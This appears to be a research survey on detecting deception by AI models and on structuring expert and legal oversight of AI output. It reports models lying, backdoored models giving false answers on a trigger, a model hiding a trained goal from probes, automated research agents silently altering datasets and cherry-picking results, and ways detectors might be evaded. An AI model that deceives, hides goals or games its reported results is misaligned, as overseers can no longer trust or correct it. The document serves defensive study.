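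A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector works at the chosen threshold. If the detector in the example raises an alarm only at a score of 10, it catches nothing, but its AUROC is still 0.78. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. One widely cited probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold, and after they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

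### Answers that models defend but don't believe

Asad and colleagues use "belief" for a model's rating of how likely its answer is to be true, and "commitment" for its rating of how firmly it could defend that answer. The table gives the averages for one model, Qwen3-32B, on scenarios with conflicting motives and pressures.

| Answers | Belief | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Not deceptive, no instruction to deceive | 0.81 | 0.74 |
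| Deceptive, no instruction to deceive | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Deceptive, told to make a false answer seem honest | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Deceptive, told to give a false answer with maximum certainty | 0.05 | 0.73 |

Commitment exceeded belief in all three deceptive rows. In the last row, commitment was almost as high as for answers that weren't deceptive, but belief stayed near the bottom of the scale.

Low belief detected deception with AUROCs of up to 0.99 when researchers had instructed the model to deceive, and up to 0.89 when it deceived without being told to. The 0.99 is probably inflated because it pools answers given under different instructions, so the detector may partly be picking up the instruction to give a false answer. The 0.89 is also a best case, since the AUROC for another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, was only 0.72 on one benchmark.

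Asad and colleagues showed two models their own answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. The models gave their unprompted deceptive answers average belief ratings of 0.16 to 0.56, and the other answers 0.77 to 0.81, so the low ratings don't come only from the prompt that produced the lie.

Readers respond to commitment instead. Students favoured the deceptive answer with higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons (78%; 95% confidence interval 64% to 89%). The two answers came from different versions of a model, so another difference between them may have persuaded the students. Still, the result suggests that readers are persuaded by something other than what exposes the lie, since the model's doubt may not appear in the answer at all.

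Asking a model what it believes fails as a detector when training has changed what the model reports as true. Asad and colleagues tested models trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained a harmless trigger, such as a woman's name. Versions of Gemma and Qwen gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen version, no confidence measure separated false answers from correct ones better than chance. Asad and colleagues think these models behave as though they believe the false answers. If so, the models aren't lying by the MASK benchmark's definition, but a user who trusted the detector would still be misled.

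### How much access and data a detector needs

The triggered models come from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. It covers several kinds of lie by open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Existing detectors performed near chance in many of its settings and did especially badly when nothing in the conversation revealed the lie.

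Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench to measure what a lie detector needs. They trained probes on conversations in which four models, instructed either to be truthful or to deceive, judged whether statements were true. They varied the probe's size, how much of the model it had access to, and the number of training conversations.

With no access to internal layers, a probe trained on 3,000 conversations reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one internal layer, a probe reached 0.92 with 100 training conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The gain from internal access varies between models. Using only the reply text, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral.

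Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a model under pressure not to help with something harmful chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 in that setting, no better than guessing.

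More training data usually made these scores slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. Faulty labels may also explain some of the failure, since Cooney and colleagues found noise in the labels of a harm-pressure setting.

### From prompted lies to trained lies

If a model learned to deceive during training, its prompt may contain no instruction to lie for a detector to pick up. To test detectors on such models, Cooney and colleagues used their 13 models with hidden beliefs and compared the results with those for prompted lies by the same base models. The median scores follow.

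| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |

The middle row shows a threshold failing. The probe still ranked most lies above most honest answers, but its alarm was almost useless.

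GPT-5.5 Pro still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 when it read the models' reasoning. However, Cooney and colleagues had discarded conversations in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, and this favours a judge that reads the reasoning.

Training doesn't explain every drop in the table. Cooney and colleagues also instructed ordinary models to hide what they believed about the user's gender. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" did well again, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but the other two detectors stayed near chance. Those two seem to have struggled with this style of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it.

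At least when models are prompted to lie, their lies seem to get easier to detect as the models improve. Across 31 models, all four of Cooney and colleagues' detectors did better on the more capable ones. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), probes were likewise no better than chance on the smallest models, 70 to 80% accurate on larger ones, and more than 90% accurate on versions that reason before answering.

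In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on trained lies. They assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 types and trained larger probes that could combine information from several layers and many words. They tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own, all of which denied having a hidden goal. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a hidden belief about gender, and 0.63 for one that underperformed on maths.

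In one test, two models each denied having a particular goal, and only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the conversations had the same form, so even an expert in the subject could not have told the lies from the honest denials by reading them. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

The strong results may not be due entirely to the larger probes. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after "Did you respond truthfully?" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a judge could recognise in the model's reasoning and honest denials that the judge did not flag, which may have removed the hardest cases.

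A probe can miss a model's hidden goal if an auditor tests the model with only one kind of user. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. When the model's instructions described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of its false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When they described the user as being on the free plan, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that may not "believe" it has the goal.

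Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms where deception is rare. If 1% of cases were deceptive, a detector that caught 94% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of honest cases would be right in only about 32% of its flags.

The probes are also meant to detect only statements that a model believes to be false, not answers that mislead through omission or framing.

None of the results on trained lies show how well detectors would work against a model trained to evade them. Cooney and colleagues consider testing this an important next step. Cundy and Gleave's detector relied partly on a response's phrasing, so adversarial wording could fool it. Using a lie detector in training can make a model either more honest or more evasive, as their title indicates.

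### Comparing detectors with people

No published study seems to have tested domain experts and automated detectors on the same deceptive answers from AI models and checked both against an independent standard. The closest comparisons involve human lies. In the 2025 experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people and an AI lie detector rated the same statements, but the detector was fictitious.

Automated detectors of human lies do better than unaided people, though on different material. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 54% for people in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. Newer language models had not improved the results. The detectors' true advantage over people is uncertain, because only about 12% of the reports used data in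 which someone could verify who had lied, and only 24% of the detection models had been tested on independent data.

A more basic problem is that studies of AI deception often score detectors against human verdicts. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are deceptive, and that experts recognise 40 of these and label the other 60 answers honest. A detector that copies the experts' verdicts will get a perfect score. A detector that correctly flags all 50 will appear to raise ten false alarms among the 60 answers labelled honest, a rate of 17%. The better detector therefore gets a lower score, and this method can never show that a detector outperforms the experts.

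Asad and colleagues' AUROCs depend indirectly on human judgment. GPT-5-Nano labeled which answers were deceptive, using the models' reasoning, and the researchers checked its labels against the majority verdicts of students who could also read the reasoning. It flagged 89% of the answers that the students called deceptive, and the students agreed with 94% of its flags. But the labels from three other AI models given the same instructions matched GPT-5-Nano's on only 70% to 82% of a separate sample. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that no true labels exist for these answers.

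Careful human labeling is also slow. To check GPT-5's work as an auditor, one of Xu and colleagues' experts took three hours to review one 16-turn interaction. The expert disagreed with GPT-5 about one turn, in which an agent cited a source for a measure of success and then proposed a target that wasn't in the source. GPT-5 called this falsification, while the expert considered it a harmless suggestion. GPT-5's verdicts may have influenced the review if the expert had already seen them, as early flags influenced people who watched *Golden Balls*.

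Three experts also labelled 155 turns from ten interactions. Xu and colleagues report their agreement with GPT-5 as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.73, which would mean that GPT-5 and the experts agreed on about 87% of the turns if each had flagged half of them. The main experiment covered 11 models with 20 interactions each, or at least 3,080 turns. At 11 minutes per turn, one expert would need more than 560 hours to check them all, which explains why researchers use an AI auditor for most of the work.

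Researchers can reduce this dependence on human verdicts by establishing facts in advance. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, a written policy and a customer's record determine what the customer is owed. An AI judge must quote the false claim, and software checks that the quote appears in the conversation. The researchers also included 48 cases in which refusing the customer was correct, to test whether the judge could tell a justified refusal from a false one. But they checked in advance only whether the model knew what the customer was owed, so an invented fee or deadline could still be an honest error.

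Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, such as a tool's output. They estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong, but they measured this against the judgment of another AI model, Claude Fable 5.

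## How to arrange expert review so that it catches more

An organisation that relies on experts to check AI output can decide when they see the AI's answer, what else they see, what help they get and how many of them read each answer. These choices can change how much deception the experts catch, even if none of them gets better at spotting it.

### Who answers first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they made their own diagnosis. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw its analysis first. The other group answered using ordinary references, then gave the system the case and their answers, which they could revise.

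Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16).

This is weak evidence that showing the AI's answer first helps physicians catch errors, because the AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians did well to follow it, and nobody had planted errors for them to catch. Other trials have the same limitation. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians scored 57.5% with AI and 37.2% without it, while the AI alone scored 77.1%. When the AI is that much better than the clinicians, any arrangement that makes them rely on it more will raise their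 scores.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are less easily misled by deliberately wrong AI advice if they make their own judgment before seeing it. Trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched an expert panel's choice. Each of the others contained one central error in professional-sounding prose. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

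When the advice was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own judgment first had 1.9 times the odds of ending with the right plan and reason as those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6), and 0.4 times the odds of copying the misleading recommendation completely. When the advice was sound, their odds of being right were 0.82 times as high (0.60 to 1.13). That difference could be chance, but recording a judgment first could also make trainees less likely to be right when the advice is sound.

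Whether that possible drawback matters depends on how often the advice is misleading. Suppose that trainees who see the advice first are right 40% of the time when it is misleading and 70% when it is sound. By Yan's odds ratios, trainees who judge first would be right 56% and 66% of the time. Judging first would then raise overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice were misleading. At lower rates, trainees would still catch more misleading advice, but they would also reject some sound advice. A hospital that uses experts mainly to catch deception should probably accept that tradeoff. The trainees weren't experienced professionals, though, and they saw misleading advice far more often than a physician is likely to.

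Answering before seeing the AI's output seems to make people rely on it less, but not judge it any better. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, participants who gave a provisional answer first agreed less with the AI whether or not it was right. They took no longer over the task, but when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the task over to the other. These findings don't rule out having reviewers write down an answer first, but they suggest that someone should follow up when a reviewer disagrees with the AI.

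The trial by Everett and colleagues also revealed a flaw in the usual way of having physicians answer first. The physicians pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician had proposed for the same case only 3% of the time. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the trial, connects this to sycophancy. The remedy is for the physician to record an answer where the model can't see it, and for the model to answer from the case alone, before anyone compares the two.

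### Working files

An expert who reads only a finished answer can't see what the model tried and left out. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) studies how much this matters in two AI systems that do machine learning research from the first idea to the finished paper.

Their preprint, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), gives an example. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a sound method could be right at most about 80% or 70% of the time. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. In those runs, it had cut down the dataset it was given or made up a new one, and its papers didn't always mention this. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels would have seen only an excellent result.

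Both systems also chose which experiments to report partly by looking at the final test results, which is like running many trials and publishing the luckiest. When the researchers reversed the order of the test results, The AI Scientist v2 chose, 49% of the time, the experiment that had done worst in training and validation, which it had never chosen before the reversal. A reader could not tell from a paper about the chosen experiment how the system had picked it.

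Luo and colleagues then built a balanced collection of faulty and sound projects, some with planted faults, and had an auditor look for the faults. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% of the time with the logs and code as well. The F1 scores, which combine the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct, were 0.42 and 0.81. If these figures pool all the projects, they imply roughly the following.

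| Material | Hit rate | False alarm rate | A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 34% | 26% | 1.3 |
| Paper, logs and code | 79% | 16% | 5 |

The auditor was a language model following written rules for each kind of fault, and human experts might do better or worse. They would probably also do poorly with the paper alone, since it lacks the information they would need. They are less certain to match the model's good result, because they can't read thousands of lines of logs in minutes as it can.

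Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence that the systems deliberately manipulated their measures of success. Choosing results because they look good could still count as deception under Park's definition.

Logs are only useful if they are accurate. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *FARS* that departures from the plan are hard to detect afterwards when the same agent does the work and reports on it. In their automated research system, separate software gives the agent one task at a time, records its progress and checks that the outputs are complete. The system wrote 166 papers in its first public run, and the researchers kept the plans, code, logs and results behind them, including the failures. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers and found recurring problems, including some with integrity. The study didn't compare reviewers who had the files with reviewers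 who didn't.

For a physician, the equivalent of working files would be everything the model retrieved before it answered, including the trials it didn't cite. With that list, the physician could spot omissions, which are among the hardest kinds of deception to detect from the answer alone.

The model's written explanation is no substitute, because the model writes it for the reader. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that adding written reasoning to an AI system's suggestions about tutoring made people more likely to accept the wrong ones, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed advice changed how often people followed an AI system but not how well they told its good advice from its bad. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and in about two thirds of those its advice was correct.

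### Critics and debates

If the files are too long for an expert to read, another model can search them and report possible faults. The expert then only has to check each one, which is usually easier than finding it. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model to criticise code, partly on programs in which people had planted bugs. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

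In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

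These judges knew much less than the debaters, whereas a physician can read the same clinical trials as the model. Zachary Kenton and colleagues examined this difference in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same information. Debate may therefore help an expert most with facts about the model's own work, such as the contents of a long log.

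Later work has tested debate on questions people already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after advice from a single adviser.

A critic is more useful the better it recognises flaws, and recent models are good at this but not dependable. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The descriptions were around 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed about 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder version, and got credit only if they chose it in both presentation orders. The strongest models tested, Fable 5 and Opus 5, did so for about 78% to 79% of the pairs, compared with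 25% expected from random guessing.

A busy expert would find some of the mistakes hard to notice. One model preferred a flawed design because the design openly disclosed a leak of information that should have been kept out of the experiment. Another model called the same exclusion of failed cases a red flag when it read the sound version first, and a perfect solution when it read the flawed version first. An expert who saw only one of the second model's critiques would have had no sign that it could also argue the opposite.

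Asking a model about each pair twice, once in each order, is an easy safeguard. The best models were right 86% to 88% of the time when each order is counted separately, and right in both orders about 78% of the time. This implies that they contradicted themselves on roughly 18% of the pairs and were wrong in both orders on only about 4%. An expert who accepted only consistent verdicts would therefore be right about 95% of the time on those pairs and would have to examine the rest personally. With Opus 4.6, which was right in both orders only 43% of the time, consistent verdicts would be right about 80% of the time.

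The true figures may differ somewhat. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that models found easy, which makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary work. Human checkers also judged only about 86% of the pairs valid, so some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable choices.

A good critique is also wasted if it doesn't affect the verdict. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and automated reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns and still gave a score high enough for acceptance. A hospital or journal could prevent this by requiring someone to resolve each serious objection before approving the work.

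### Rare targets and planted cases

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

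Even experienced professionals miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into the normal work of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer.

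Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to say they have found something, which is reasonable if they want to make as few mistakes as possible. With a base rate of *b*, a reviewer who counts both kinds of mistake equally should flag an answer only when

probability of this evidence if deceptive / probability of this evidence if honest > (1 − *b*) / *b*

If half of the cases a reviewer sees involve deception, any evidence that favours deception is enough to make it the more likely explanation. If only 1% do, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely under deception as under honesty. A reviewer who adapts to a low base rate will therefore miss most of the deception they were hired to find. People also tend to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

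Airports add false targets so that threats don't seem rare to screeners. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and reveals that the threat was fictional after the screener has decided. This also gives the screener feedback and produces a record of how many inserted threats each screener finds.

An organisation could do the same for AI review. Specialists would verify a set of answers, then alter some of them, for example by removing a crucial trial or adding a false claim. The organisation would mix the altered and unaltered answers into reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers would know that tests occur but not which answers are tests, and would learn the result after each verdict. The organisation could then measure how often a reviewer flags altered answers (the hit rate) and verified, unaltered ones (the false alarm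 rate), which it can't do with ordinary answers. Someone would have to make sure that no altered answer reached a patient.

A reviewer who reads 20 answers a day for six months might meet 26 deceptive ones. Planting one altered answer a day would add about 130 more and raise the share of deceptive answers from 1% to nearly 6%. If the reviewer caught 70% of the altered answers, the true hit rate for answers of this kind would probably be between 62% and 77%. The reviewer would also get prompt feedback, which ordinary work seldom provides.

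Tests also give reviewers a reason to be careful. In a mathematical model by Liu and colleagues, a reviewer who is choosing between a quick look and a proper check prefers the quick look when

time saved × workload > value to the reviewer of being accurate + other costs of the quick look

As AI systems produce more work to review, careful reviewing takes more effort. Reviewers may gain little personally from being accurate if nobody ever finds out whether they were right. In a model of peer review by Liu and colleagues, random audits and rewards for careful reviewing can make it worth the effort again, but weak support may fail once quick reviewing has become the norm. The model's numbers were chosen for illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how many audits a hospital would need.

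Planted cases measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of deception that somebody thought to plant, and a real model may deceive in a way that nobody expects. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the style of the person who alters the answers. Small automated edits like those in *Tampered ML* might be harder to recognise, but that study's check suggests that 14% of the test cases were faulty. If so, a perfect reviewer could seem to miss up to 14% of the cases.

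### How many reviewers

Several reviewers can be more accurate than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose five reviewers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five reviewers are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. If all five make the same errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. If they share their errors in half of the cases and err independently in the rest, the majority is right about 64% of the time.

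A majority vote catches fewer deceptions than a single reviewer when most reviewers fall for the same deception. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of seeing through a kind of misleading answer, a majority of five will see through it 32% of the time. People who judge strangers catch 47% of lies and wrongly flag 39% of truths. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would catch 44% of lies and wrongly flag 30% of truths. The majority would make fewer mistakes overall but miss more lies.

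Verdicts can also be combined by rules other than a majority vote. The table uses the reviewer from the first section, who has a 70% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate, and again assumes independent errors.

| Rule for flagging an answer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 70% | 20% | 3% |
| Either of two reviewers flags it | 91% | 36% | 2% |
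| Both of two reviewers flag it | 49% | 4% | 11% |
| At least three of five reviewers flag it | 84% | 6% | 13% |

If a missed deception could kill a patient and a second check is cheap, a flag from either of two reviewers should trigger the check. If a flag leads to a costly investigation, both reviewers should have to agree. Five reviewers miss fewer deceptions and raise fewer false alarms than one, but they use five times as much reviewer time.

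Reviewers are never fully independent, since they trained on the same textbooks and find the same questions hard. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues nevertheless found gains from combining doctors' separate diagnoses of breast and skin cancer in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016). The combined diagnosis beat the best doctor in the group when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. An organisation that measures its reviewers' accuracy with planted cases would know which of them to combine.

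Reviewers should give their verdicts before they talk to one another. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority when AI models debate. The same could happen in a meeting where a senior physician speaks first. Copies of one model make poor additional reviewers. Liu and colleagues would not count agreement among agents that share a model or training data as independent confirmation. They propose that AI agents with different tasks prepare the evidence on a paper and that human experts settle the disputes. The experts would also inspect a random sample of the cases on which the agents agree, which could catch errors that all the agents share. Nobody seems to have tested the whole arrangement.

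### What the law assumes

Rules on AI often require human oversight without specifying any of these arrangements. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in medicine, hiring and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, and they should remain aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

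Under the Act, most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compares 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He argues that the policies then do harm because they make a faulty system look safe and let the agency that bought it blame the employee who failed to correct it.

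The evidence on experts supports much of Green's conclusion. Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 calls for, did not fully protect the trained physicians in Pakistan from errors planted in ChatGPT's output. But the conclusion is too broad if it covers every kind of oversight. A programmer who can run the code, or an auditor who has the logs, is much better placed to catch errors than an official who sees only a risk score. Article 14 also requires that people be able to stop a system, which they can do without being good at spotting individual errors. And an employee who hears an appeal can consider facts that the system never had.

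In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. His measures include collective decisions and review of the overseers themselves. Green proposes making agencies show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and letting the public review the evidence. For a hospital, that evidence could be its reviewers' hit and false alarm rates on planted cases, though Article 14 doesn't set a minimum standard for either.
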